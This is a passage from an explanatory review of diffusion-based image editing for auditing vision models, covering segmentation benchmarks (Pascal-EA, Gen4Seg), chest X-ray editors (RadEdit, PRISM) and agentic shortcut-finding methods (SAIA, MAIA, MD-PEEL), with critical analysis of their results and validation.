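$Q$, $K$ and $d$ mean the same as in prompt-to-prompt. $S'$ is 0 inside the object and $-\infty$ outside it, $\phi$ flattens $S'$ into a list, and $R$ selects the pairs to which the rule applies. Adding $-\infty$ before the softmax produces a weight of 0, so in "a photo of a wooden train", the word "wooden" has no influence outside the train. A similar rule for self-attention is meant to stop the train and the background from exchanging information.

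The printed formula is probably a simplification. $R$ contains an adjustable number $c$ that should control the strength of the edit, but multiplying 0 or $-\infty$ by a positive number changes nothing. Raising $c$ did change the results, so the software presumably uses finite values.

ControlNet also steers the new picture towards the original layout for half of the denoising. Longer use made the pictures less realistic, and shorter use let the structure drift. The pipeline does not use the object mask for changes of weather or style, which affect the whole picture, so only ControlNet and the features of the original keep the outlines in place.

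Yin and colleagues compared their edits with those of other methods using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. For changes of material, their method scored 0.185 and prompt-to-prompt scored 0.367, so their pictures stayed closer to the originals. But an editor that changes nothing would score 0, so a low score doesn't show that an edit succeeded. LPIPS also doesn't directly measure whether the outlines moved.

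### Which attributes lowered the scores

The main benchmark, Pascal-EA, contains edited photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday pictures with 20 kinds of object, such as trains, boats and dogs. Yin and colleagues deliberately chose unusual attributes and manually discarded pictures with noticeable errors.

They tested five models with a fixed list of classes (DeepLabV3+, OCRNet, Segmenter, Segformer and Mask2Former) and six open-vocabulary models, which accept class names as text (CATSeg, OVSeg, ODISE, X-Decoder and two versions of SEEM). On reconstructed photographs with no change requested, the average mIoU was 86.21%. The table shows how far each edit lowered it.

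| Kind of attribute | Drop in mIoU, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Object colour | violet 9.68, pink 8.27, multicoloured 12.01 |
| Object material | wood 19.65, stone 19.54, metal 18.74, paper 31.22 |
| Object pattern | dotted 8.95, striped 7.96 |
| Image style | snowy 8.14, painting 7.25, sketch 56.53 |

Each model scored one to two points lower on the reconstructions than on the original photographs. Measuring the drops from the reconstruction scores removes this effect, but as with LANCE, an edit can leave traces that a reconstruction doesn't.

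Yin and colleagues suspect that materials matter so much because the models rely on texture. That is plausible, but editing a train to look like paper also changes the picture more than making it pink does. They acknowledge that changing an object's material to wood sometimes also turns it brown, so some of the measured effect of material may come from colour.

Scores fell gradually as the edit strength $c$ increased. Between $c = 1$ and $c = 3$, Segformer's mIoU fell from 60.55% to 49.75% on wooden objects and from 71.91% to 60.88% on snowy scenes. These drops are consistent with the model's performance depending on the attributes, although a stronger edit may also do more accidental damage to the image.

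Edits probably reduce performance more for some classes than for others. In an analysis of OCRNet and SEEM, edits lowered the scores for dogs, cats and horses more than for buses and trains. But the editor also has trouble preserving animals' faces, which may explain part of the difference. The editor has similar trouble with people and overlapping objects.

Higher accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't guarantee a smaller drop. Mask2Former was the most accurate model with a fixed class list, yet it lost the most, 24.17 points on average. CATSeg lost the least, 12.61. Yin and colleagues conclude that the two older convolutional networks lost less than Segformer and Mask2Former, but their numbers don't fully support this, because DeepLabV3+, one of the two, lost 17.86 points and Segformer lost 16.38.

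### Weather in street scenes

Yin and colleagues made snowy, rainy, foggy and night-time versions of street photographs from Cityscapes, a standard collection with a class map for each picture. They judged the quality of the edits against ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken in bad conditions. By FID, the edited snow, rain and fog scenes were more realistic than those in three older synthetic collections. The night scenes were worse than those in one older collection, which Yin and colleagues attribute to diffusion models' difficulty with brightness.

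They used the edited streets to train segmentation models, not to score existing ones. This raised Segformer's average mIoU on the real ACDC photographs from 47.04% to 52.03%, and raised the average for HRNet, a convolutional network, from 41.48% to 46.57%. Improvement on real photographs is better evidence than FID that the edits capture something about bad weather. But both models lost more than four points on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, even though the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all datasets.

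*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the pipeline into Gen4Seg. To keep an edit from spreading beyond its target, which the paper calls "edits leakage", Gen4Seg restores the original image's latent values outside the mask at every denoising step. It can also shrink or move an object, and it applies the same transformation to the segmentation map so that the map still matches the image.

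The extended paper compares Gen4Seg with GenVal, another generator of street scenes. GenVal works only from the class map and text, and altered the layout. DILLEMA, which also edits driving scenes, has a similar weakness because it keeps the outlines but not the original pixels. Gen4Seg preserves the layout better because it also uses features of the original photograph.

The results for 13 models show how much the ranking of attributes depends on the photographs. The drops are again measured from reconstructions, in percentage points.

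| Photographs | Colour | Material | Weather | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 2.7 | 23.2 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| COCO | 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Material had by far the largest effect on the Pascal photographs, but a smaller effect than weather or style on the COCO photographs. A ranking based on only one collection would therefore be wrong for the other.

Gen4Seg's validator may also hide failures. After a CLIP check on the whole image, it runs a segmentation model trained on real photographs and computes the model's loss at each pixel, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct class. It excludes a pixel from the score if the loss is more than double or less than half the class's average on real photographs.

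For example, if the average loss for "bus" is 0.3, the upper limit is 0.6. When the checking model misclassifies a pixel of a bus, its confidence in "bus" is at most 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.69 and the filter excludes the pixel. The score of another model under test therefore won't show any mistakes it shares with the checking model. Yin and colleagues recognise that useful edits also cause large losses and say they set the limit at double the average to avoid excessive filtering, but that limit can still be strict.

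### Why a new caption isn't enough for an X-ray

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *RadEdit* that LANCE's editing method is unsuitable for medical images. They trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays from three collections, then tried to edit X-rays as LANCE does, with a caption for the whole image and no mask. They wrote the captions by hand, so they tested LANCE's editing method but not its captioner or language model.

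In one example, an edit meant to remove a pneumothorax also removed the chest drain. In another, the editor kept most of the drain but failed to remove the pneumothorax properly. It also altered the patient's heart, abdomen, face and arms so much that the original and edited X-rays could have come from different people. An edit to remove the signs of COVID-19 deleted the marker that identifies the left or right side of the body.

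Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the missing drains to correlations in the diffusion model's training data. They suggest that the wider damage may have occurred because the model, which had not been trained on the collections these X-rays came from, was making the X-rays look more like its own training images. Changing settings such as the guidance weight didn't help.

These examples don't show how often the failures occur, but a separate test measured the effect on lung outlines. The researchers added pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs, to healthy X-rays. A segmentation model then outlined the lungs, and they compared its outlines with the original maps using the Dice score:

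$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

The segmentation model scored 95.5% on the unedited X-rays, 93.9% on edits made with RadEdit, the team's own method, and 78.9% on LANCE's edits. Both methods used the same request, so the difficulty of seeing lungs through fluid can't easily explain the difference between them. But LANCE's edits also tended to reduce contrast, which could have caused segmentation errors even where the lungs hadn't moved.

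### The edit mask and the keep mask

RadEdit uses two masks: an edit mask for the area to change and a keep mask for the area to preserve. Let $x_t$ be the picture at step $t$. RadEdit works as follows:

1. It makes a noisy copy of the original, $\hat{x}_t$, for every step. It also calculates the extra noise $z_t$ that leads from each copy to the next, cleaner one.
2. It starts from the noisiest copy. At each step, guidance exaggerates the new text's effect on the predicted noise, which gives $\tilde{\epsilon}_t$. The guidance weight is 15, twice LANCE's.
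3. It uses the exaggerated prediction only inside the edit mask:

$$\epsilon_t = m_{\text{edit}} \odot \tilde{\epsilon}_t + (1-m_{\text{edit}}) \odot \epsilon_{\varnothing,t}$$

4. It removes some of the predicted noise and adds $z_t$, which gives $x_{t-1}$.
5. It undoes any change inside the keep mask by restoring the noisy copy of the original:

$$x_{t-1}^{\text{new}} = x_{t-1} + m_{\text{keep}} \odot (\hat{x}_{t-1} - x_{t-1})$$

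The first step is called DDPM inversion. Unlike the DDIM inversion described earlier, it gives each noisy copy independent noise, which better preserves the structure of the original. The choice mattered a lot in the edema test, where RadEdit scored only 86.2% with DDIM inversion. Using DDPM inversion improved LANCE's edits by just 1.2 points, so good outlines required both the masks and DDPM inversion.

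A drain may run across the collapsed part of a lung, so the two masks can overlap. The keep mask takes priority there because RadEdit applies it last. Areas outside both masks can change slightly to fit the edit, but the new text doesn't steer them directly. Letting these areas change avoids the visible seam that an editor can leave when it changes nothing outside a single mask.

RadEdit applies the masks to the latent, in which a 512-by-512 image becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the masks protect regions less precisely than they would in the image itself. The researchers widened the masks for pneumothorax and for chest drains, which appear as thin lines, by five pixels because the hand-drawn masks often missed the edges.

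The masks also need to be accurate. DiffEdit, another editor, predicts its own mask from the difference between two prompts. When Pérez-García and colleagues tested it on pneumothorax, its masks had a Dice score of only 18.4%. The masks often included the drain because the diffusion model linked the disease with its treatment.

### Three tests on X-rays

Pérez-García and colleagues ran each test on a model they expected to be weak and on a comparison model trained on more suitable data. The comparison helps show whether the edits would have caused errors in any model. They measured classifiers by accuracy and lung segmentation by Dice score.

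| Edit | Weak model, real images | Weak model, edited images | Comparison model, real images | Comparison model, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 signs removed | 99.1% | 5.5% | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | 93.3% | 17.9% | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| Edema added | 97.4% | 93.8% | 95.5% | 93.9% |
| Pacemaker added | 97.4% | 85.0% | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| Consolidation added | 97.4% | 85.9% | 95.5% | 88.1% |

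The weak classifier was trained on chest X-rays with COVID-19 from one data source and X-rays without it from another, so it could learn to recognise the source by its markers or the way it framed the chest. RadEdit removed the signs of disease inside boxes that the dataset provided and kept everything outside them, including the markers. The classifier still returned "COVID-19" for 94.5% of the 2,774 edited images.

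The comparison classifier was trained on positive and negative images from the same source, so it couldn't use the source to tell them apart. It was right on 76.0% of the edited images, while the weak classifier was right on 5.5%. On average, therefore, the comparison classifier was right and the weak classifier wrong on at least 70.5% of the images, so failed edits probably don't account for most of the weak classifier's errors.

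Only 1% of the images used to train the weak pneumothorax classifier showed a drain without a pneumothorax. Its real test set had 16 such images, and RadEdit produced about 630 more. The classifier labelled 82.1% of the edited images "pneumothorax". If it did the same on real X-rays, it would be little use for checking whether treatment with a drain had worked.

The comparison classifier, which also learned to outline pneumothoraces and drains, did much better, but its accuracy was still 12 points lower on the edited images than on the real test set. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this drop to a mild dependence on drains, but traces of pneumothorax that RadEdit failed to remove would also lower the accuracy.

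**Lung segmentation.** The weak model was trained on 911 X-rays, mostly of healthy patients, and the comparison model on about 169,000 with a variety of abnormalities. RadEdit added edema, pacemakers or consolidation (areas where fluid or tissue fills the air spaces) inside the lungs. The weak model drew its outline around the pacemakers and often left out the consolidated areas.

The errors are easy to see in the pictures, but they are less specific to the weak model than its scores suggest. Adding a pacemaker lowered the weak model's score by 12.4 points and the comparison model's by 8.2. The difference of about four points is evidence that the comparison model's more varied training data helped. The other 8.2 points could be lost because both models depend on healthy-looking lungs, or because the edited lungs no longer matched the original maps.

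### PRISM: editing X-rays without masks

In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) report much better results from edits guided by language alone. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, after turning its yes-or-no disease labels into short captions. A user can then remove medical devices from an X-ray by changing "with lots of medical devices" to "without medical devices" in the caption.

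Kumar and colleagues checked their edits with a classifier that has four outputs: pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), enlarged heart, no finding, and support devices. In their examples, the output for the edited finding flips, while those for the other findings stay the same. They take this as evidence that PRISM can change one attribute at a time.

However, their results include a clear exception. When they asked PRISM to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed the pacemaker but left other devices in place. When they asked it to remove a pleural effusion from a patient who also had an enlarged heart, the pacemaker stayed. Pacemakers can be part of the treatment for an enlarged heart, so PRISM seems to have learned the same kind of link as that between drains and pneumothorax.

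The classifier's four outputs can fail to reveal this error. The "support devices" output covers pacemakers, tubes and wires together, so it can correctly stay positive after the pacemaker disappears. One attempt to remove devices also made the patient look more female, and another rebuilt the anatomy badly, but none of the outputs covers the patient's sex or bone shape.

PRISM also has trouble reproducing the small text in the corner of an X-ray, even when no change is requested. That would be a serious problem in the COVID-19 test, which depends on keeping the marks that show where an X-ray came from.

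### When a classifier agrees with an edit

A classifier's output can't prove that an edit made the requested change and nothing else. Different X-rays can receive the same labels, so unintended changes may leave the classification the same. The classification can also change when the editor hasn't made the requested change. If a pneumothorax classifier relies on drains, removing only the drain would flip its answer while the lung remained collapsed.

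Disagreement between a classifier and an edit is equally hard to interpret. When PRISM removed the devices from one X-ray, the classifier still detected them. Kumar and colleagues think it had learned to associate devices with pleural effusion, which was still visible. They retrained it with PRISM's edited images, and the new version no longer detected the devices. Its accuracy on real X-rays also rose, from 80% to 88% for pleural effusion and from 86% to 88% for devices. The edits improved the classifier, but because it was trained on PRISM's images, it can't provide an independent check of PRISM's edits.

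Vision-language models have similar limits. Kumar and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaVA-Med whether an X-ray showed a pleural effusion before and after PRISM removed it. Both models answered yes for the original image and no for the edited one. But Claude placed the original effusion on one side of the chest and LLaVA-Med placed it on both, a difference that the yes-or-no answers did not reveal.

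RadEdit's validator is no better suited to finding a missing drain. It uses LANCE's directional score but replaces CLIP with encoders trained on X-rays and radiology reports. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that these encoders may be biased and that the score can't detect the kind of damage they found in LANCE's edits.

RadEdit's comparison classifiers are more useful because they were trained on data in which the suspected shortcut was weaker or absent. If such a classifier performs well on the edited X-rays, that is evidence that the edits didn't fail widely. But any particular X-ray could still contain other changes, especially ones the classifier doesn't respond to.

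### Human readers and newer editors

Neither *RadEdit* nor *PRISM* reports a test in which radiologists judged the edits without knowing which method had made them. Afaq and Raza (2026) come closer to such a test in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*. They ran RadEdit, PRISM and two other editors, one of them their own, on 2,400 requests to add or remove a disease. An edit counted as valid only if it made the requested change, made no unintended change to other findings or devices, and was of good quality.

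| Editor | Requested change made | Unintended change | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadEdit | 92.0% | 7.0% | 82.7% |
| InstructX2X | 92.8% | 8.0% | 79.1% |
| PRISM | 93.2% | 9.0% | 78.3% |
| Afaq and Raza's editor | 97.4% | 0.8% | 93.5% |

By this measure, RadEdit is only slightly cleaner than PRISM. But the requests covered six diseases, and an average can hide a high failure rate for one pair, such as pneumothorax and drains. All the X-rays also came from one collection, which Afaq and Raza used to train their own editor.

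Two readers judged the images for 240 of the requests without knowing which editor had made each image. They found unintended changes in 7.1% of RadEdit's images and 1.7% of the new editor's, close to the rates in the larger test. Afaq and Raza don't say whether the readers were radiologists, and this check didn't include PRISM.

After generating an image, the new editor restores the original pixels outside a mask that it has learned to predict. This simple step accounts for much of its success. A version with the step but without the editor's more complex control of the denoising still produced valid edits 91.8% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the full method without the step.

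Restoring pixels guarantees that nothing changes outside the mask, but the mask may be in the wrong place. Afaq and Raza therefore measured preservation in regions chosen independently of the mask. They also counted devices, which survived in 476 of 480 edits of X-rays that contained them. This overall count doesn't show how often a drain survives when the editor removes the collapsed lung beside it, which is the rate that matters for the pneumothorax test.

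*Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) still uses RadEdit, with prompts that list the findings that should be present and avoid the word "remove". These prompts resemble the radiology reports that RadEdit's diffusion model was trained on. They don't replace a keep mask, since a list of diseases doesn't specify which drain to preserve.

Such masks are hard to obtain. CheXpert doesn't record which X-rays show a chest drain, according to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which studies the same shortcut without editing images. Its researchers obtained drain labels for some of the X-rays and trained a detector to find drains in others. They then built a test set of 100 real X-rays, with 25 for each combination of drain and pneumothorax. Real X-rays need no check for editing errors, but with only 25 showing a drain and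 no pneumothorax, one misclassified X-ray changes the measured accuracy on that group by four percentage points.

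## Agents that choose each edit from earlier results

LANCE chooses every edit before it runs the classifier, so it tests attributes the classifier ignores as much as those it depends on. It also can't follow up on a result. When a change of breed lowered the classifier's confidence in "dog sled", a useful next step would have been to keep the breed and change only the coat colour. LANCE leaves that step to a person and never retests the conclusion the person draws.

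A language model can plan these follow-up experiments as an agent, which means it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, searches for the attributes that raise or lower a vision model's score for an object, then tests its conclusion.

### What SAIA took from MAIA

SAIA builds on an earlier agent, MAIA, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024). MAIA gives GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads text and images, tools for experimenting on other models. One tool finds the 15 ImageNet photographs that produce the strongest response, another generates pictures with Stable Diffusion, and a third edits pictures with InstructPix2Pix. GPT-4V calls these tools by writing a short Python program, then looks at the resulting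 images and scores before writing the next one.

MAIA's main task was to describe single neurons, the units inside a network that respond to particular visual patterns. In one experiment, it had the editor add antelope horns to a horse to see whether a neuron responded to the horns. The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), also describes a preliminary search for biases in ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses the same loop to name visual concepts, and its agent is instructed to conclude after 25 rounds.

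An agent that has formed a hypothesis may interpret every new result as support for it. MAIA can therefore get image descriptions from a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments. Even so, Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on too few images.

SAIA keeps MAIA's tools and its cycle of hypothesis and experiment. It replaces GPT-4V with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and InstructPix2Pix with InstructDiffusion, another editor that follows instructions. Its main addition is a second stage that tests the conclusion on new images.

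### One case, step by step

The paper illustrates this second stage with a model that detects teddy bears. A full run works as follows:

1. SAIA retrieves the photographs with the highest teddy-bear scores and summarises what they have in common.
2. It lists several hypotheses, such as a preference for certain settings.
3. It writes edit instructions to test them. For example, it could ask the editor to replace a bedroom with a classroom. SAIA's prompt warns against instructions that begin with "remove" and recommends "replace ... with ..." instead.
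4. It compares the scores before and after each edit, revises the list and runs more experiments until it settles on an explanation. In this case, it concluded that the model prefers teddy bears in educational settings.
5. A separate copy of Claude writes ten descriptions of teddy bears that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten that should score low. An image generator, Flux.1-dev, turns them into pictures.
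6. The model scores the 20 pictures. If the averages of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops.

The teddy-bear conclusion failed this test because the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, not to pictures of educational settings in general. SAIA used this result to guide a new round of experiments.

At the start of a new round, the prompt attributes the old conclusion to "a fellow scientist" and gives the scores of the 20 generated pictures and of ten real photographs. The attribution may make Claude more willing to criticise the conclusion. SAIA allows at most ten rounds and usually stops after two to four. If no conclusion passes, it returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour.

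### Results on 130 models with known dependencies

To find out whether SAIA's conclusions are correct, its developers built 130 models with planted dependencies. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. If $O(x)$ is the detector's score for an image $x$ that contains the object, the combined score is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

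With $\alpha = 0.9$, a bench detector that depends on beaches gives a bench elsewhere a tenth of its usual score. The paper describes the multiplier as $\alpha$, but also states that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger dependency, which is true only if the multiplier is $1-\alpha$.

The planted attributes include colours, materials, settings, and the age or gender of a person near the object. Some are deliberately unusual. For example, one tie detector gives higher scores when the person is a woman. SAIA did worse on the unusual attributes, probably because both Claude and the image generator are biased towards the usual combinations.

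The main measure is how well a conclusion predicts the model's scores on 20 generated images, half of which should score high and half low. The average rose over successive rounds and ended above that of a MAIA-style agent with the same language model and tools but no second stage. It also beat the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so more attempts alone don't explain the improvement. The paper plots these gains without stating their size.

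This measure favours SAIA, however, because SAIA keeps revising its conclusion until it does well on almost the same test. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 was given the true dependency and two descriptions of it, and chose the closer one. For strong dependencies, it chose SAIA's description over each of three alternatives in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would be chance. One alternative ran no experiments and only described the highest-scoring images, so many of the planted dependencies may have been visible in those images.

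Self-reflection helped most with models that need two attributes together, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in four of five such models, and the MAIA-style agent in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA identified both in only one of five models. The paper suggests that SAIA stops searching once it finds the first attribute, but that would not explain the three models in which it found neither. A more likely reason is that either attribute keeps the score high when the other is removed, as when an edit turns a wooden bench on a beach into a metal one. The flip-rate test missed Alavi's redundant shortcuts for the same reason.

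The benchmark is also easier than a search for unknown shortcuts. SAIA's prompt includes instructions to consider settings, race, gender and age, and an example of a bias involving surfboards on a beach. Several planted dependencies are of these kinds. All the planted dependencies can be described in a few words, unlike many of the textures and small marks that a real classifier might use.

### Classrooms and crosswalks

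The developers also ran SAIA on two widely used models: CLIP, and YOLOv8, which detects objects for self-driving cars. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies partly on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8 relies partly on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. The developers then collected real photographs with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and object | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
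|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

Every difference has the same direction in real photographs as in generated ones, and the paper calls this strong support. The support is much stronger for YOLOv8 than for CLIP. The gap for teachers shrank from 0.05 in generated images to 0.02 in real photographs, and a similar gap for wine glasses shrank from 0.06 to 0.01. The paper gives no margins of error, so differences this small could be due to the choice of photographs.

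The pedestrian result is large, but crosswalks may not explain all of it. In found photographs, people on a crosswalk are often in full view in front of the camera, while people elsewhere may be further away or partly hidden behind parked cars, so comparing these photographs doesn't separate the effect of the crosswalk from the effects of distance and visibility.

The two models also differ in what counts as a mistake. A driving system has to detect pedestrians even when they are away from a crosswalk. But a teacher in a park may look like anyone else, so it is reasonable for CLIP to rely on the classroom. SAIA reports dependencies, and the user decides which ones are harmful.

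### What the edits contributed

None of the scores in the table come from edited images. SAIA uses edits in its first stage, to explore hypotheses, and then tests its conclusions on pictures generated from scratch. The first-stage edits can be of generated pictures as well as photographs. The paper doesn't report how SAIA performs without its editor, so it is unknown how much the edits of real photographs helped.

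Some evidence suggests that edits serve as a backup. When the image generator didn't follow a prompt, SAIA often edited one of the high-scoring photographs instead.

The same image generator made all 20 pictures in SAIA's final test, so editing traces can't explain why one group scores higher. But the groups can differ in more than the chosen attribute. For example, teachers in generated classrooms may be standing at a blackboard and facing the viewer, while teachers elsewhere may be sitting or walking. Editing a real photograph keeps most of these details fixed but may damage the object.

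Evidence from both would therefore be more convincing than evidence from either alone. To test the crosswalk finding, a researcher could take street photographs with pedestrians on crosswalks, replace the painted stripes with plain asphalt, and run YOLOv8 on both versions. As a placebo edit, the researcher could repaint an equally large patch of road elsewhere in the picture.

### Starting from the classifier's mistakes

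SAIA starts from the images with the highest scores. These have many things in common, most of which may not matter. Alavi narrows the search by comparing them with images that the classifier gets wrong. The method, MD-PEEL (mistake-driven propose, edit, evaluate, learn), assembles two groups of photographs for each class:

- The "history" group contains the 500 training photographs that the classifier gets right with the largest margins.
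- The "trouble" group contains up to 200 photographs that the classifier has not trained on and either gets wrong or barely gets right.

If a classifier relies on a shortcut, the photographs where the shortcut fails should end up in the trouble group. For "country" cars, one of the two classes in UrbanCars, an average of 77% of the trouble group showed a city background, compared with none of the history group.

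Qwen2.5-VL-7B captions the photographs in both groups. CLIP measures how strongly each photograph matches common words from the captions, and a statistical test finds the words that separate the groups. A language model also reads a sample of the captions and lists differences. A larger model merges the two lists into hypotheses, such as "a countryside setting", and writes a pair of edit instructions for each. One instruction removes the attribute from history photographs, which should lower the margin, and the other adds it to trouble photographs, which should raise the margin.

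Alavi first tested the hypotheses with exact edits, in which software replaces the background, watermark or second object without changing the bird or car. Removing the countryside from the history photographs of country cars lowered the margin by 8.4 on average, and adding it to the trouble photographs raised the margin by 6.7.

These exact edits are a limited test of discovery, because the language model only had to match each hypothesis to one of three prepared operations. In the first round, the statistical test rejected none of the 89 hypotheses that matched an operation.

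The method can also run in rounds, retraining the classifier on edited images and then examining its remaining mistakes. In one run on Waterbirds-2S, the method found only the background shortcut in the first round. It found the watermark in the second, once the classifier had stopped relying on backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and shortcuts with the lowest accuracy, rose from 93.5% after the first round to 98.1% after the second.

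MD-PEEL can't find a shortcut unless the photographs outside the training set include some where the shortcut fails. In one benchmark, these photographs had the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, and the classifier got at most five per class wrong. MD-PEEL also discards hypotheses about the object itself, so it wouldn't normally find the colour and material dependencies planted in SAIA's benchmark.

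### Results with generated edits

Most photographs have no exact editor, so Alavi repeated the first round with text-guided editors, mainly inpainting, and retrained the classifiers on the results. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over three runs, except for the Waterbirds-2S figures for ordinary training and exact edits, which are averaged over five. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, used here for detecting blond hair. Spawrious contains generated pictures of four dog breeds, each with typical backgrounds.

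| Benchmark | Ordinary training | MD-PEEL, generated edits | MD-PEEL, exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2S | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | Not available |
| Spawrious, one background per breed | 55.1% | 73.2% | Not available |
| Spawrious, several backgrounds per breed | 34.1% | 46.5% | Not available |

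Training on generated edits beat ordinary training on five of the six benchmarks, but did 13 to 22 points worse than training on exact edits wherever Alavi could compare the two. The main reason is that many generated edits didn't make the requested change, as in Alavi's comparison of editors.

On CelebA, the audit of the edited images rejected every hypothesis in two of the three runs, so the classifier did not change. The third run kept two hypotheses, one about beards and one about sports stadiums, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%.

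Retraining is a useful check on a diagnosis, but an improvement in accuracy doesn't confirm every hypothesis behind the edits. In one run on the second version of Spawrious, two of the four hypotheses that Alavi kept were about whether the dog was running or standing. Accuracy still rose after retraining, perhaps because the edits for the other two hypotheses varied the backgrounds.

Edits are also not always the best way to repair a classifier. ShortcutProbe, which retrains only the last layer and makes no edits, reached 85.6% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on UrbanCars and 82.4% on CelebA. MD-PEEL has the advantage of also naming and testing the suspected shortcut.

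### Cost

A ten-round run of SAIA costs about $3 in language model fees, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. That is little money and time for one object, but testing all 1,000 ImageNet classes at three rounds each would take 500 to 1,000 hours. A tester would also have to repeat the search for every new classifier, while LANCE's images can be reused.

Alavi's experiments with generated edits took about 55 GPU-hours. Editing the training photographs took most of that time, from 2 to 14 hours per benchmark. Testing the hypotheses took only one or two hours per benchmark, so diagnosing a classifier without repairing it avoids most of the GPU time.

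### Chasing the editor's mistakes

A bad edit distorts one measurement, and an agent that chooses edits from earlier results may also base its next experiments on that measurement. Suppose an editor blurs the dog whenever it adds snow, and the blur lowers the classifier's score. The agent may attribute the drop to the snow and ask for heavier snow, frost and ice. If the editor blurs the dog in these pictures too, the new results will seem to confirm the agent's explanation.

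A search guided by the score tends to select any edit that lowers it, including edits that damage the object. In an extreme case, a neural network that Alavi trained to fool a classifier learned to cover the animals with stripes. SAIA searches much less aggressively and inspects its edited images, so it should detect damage this obvious. But it has no separate validator, and its instructions don't require a placebo edit.

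SAIA's developers tested how it handles a faulty image generator. In half of the calls, they replaced SAIA's prompt with an empty one, so the picture had nothing to do with the request. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. In another test, they made the generator favour men or women while SAIA examined a tie detector biased toward men. SAIA found the detector's bias at every level of generator bias, but needed more rounds when the generator also favoured men.

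Both tests concern the generator. Unrelated pictures are easy to spot, but the paper doesn't test whether SAIA can detect a slightly redrawn object, which is harder to notice.

### Confirming a hypothesis on fresh images

MD-PEEL tests each hypothesis on photographs from the same two groups it was derived from. If those photographs happen to share an irrelevant feature, the hypothesis may fit them better than it fits other photographs. A placebo edit of the same kind corrects for the photographs' extreme margins, but not for this difference in fit.

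SAIA avoids reusing images by generating new ones for each test, but it can repeat the test up to ten times. Suppose a conclusion passes if at least 15 of 20 images score as predicted. A worthless conclusion that is right about each image half the time would have a 2% chance of passing one test, but a 19% chance of passing at least one of ten.

A tester can guard against this as Li did, with photographs that the search hasn't used. The tester should fix the edit instruction, the placebo and the measure in advance, then use the photographs once, after the agent has stated its final conclusion. If the agent sees the results and revises its conclusion, the tester needs another set of photographs to test the new one.
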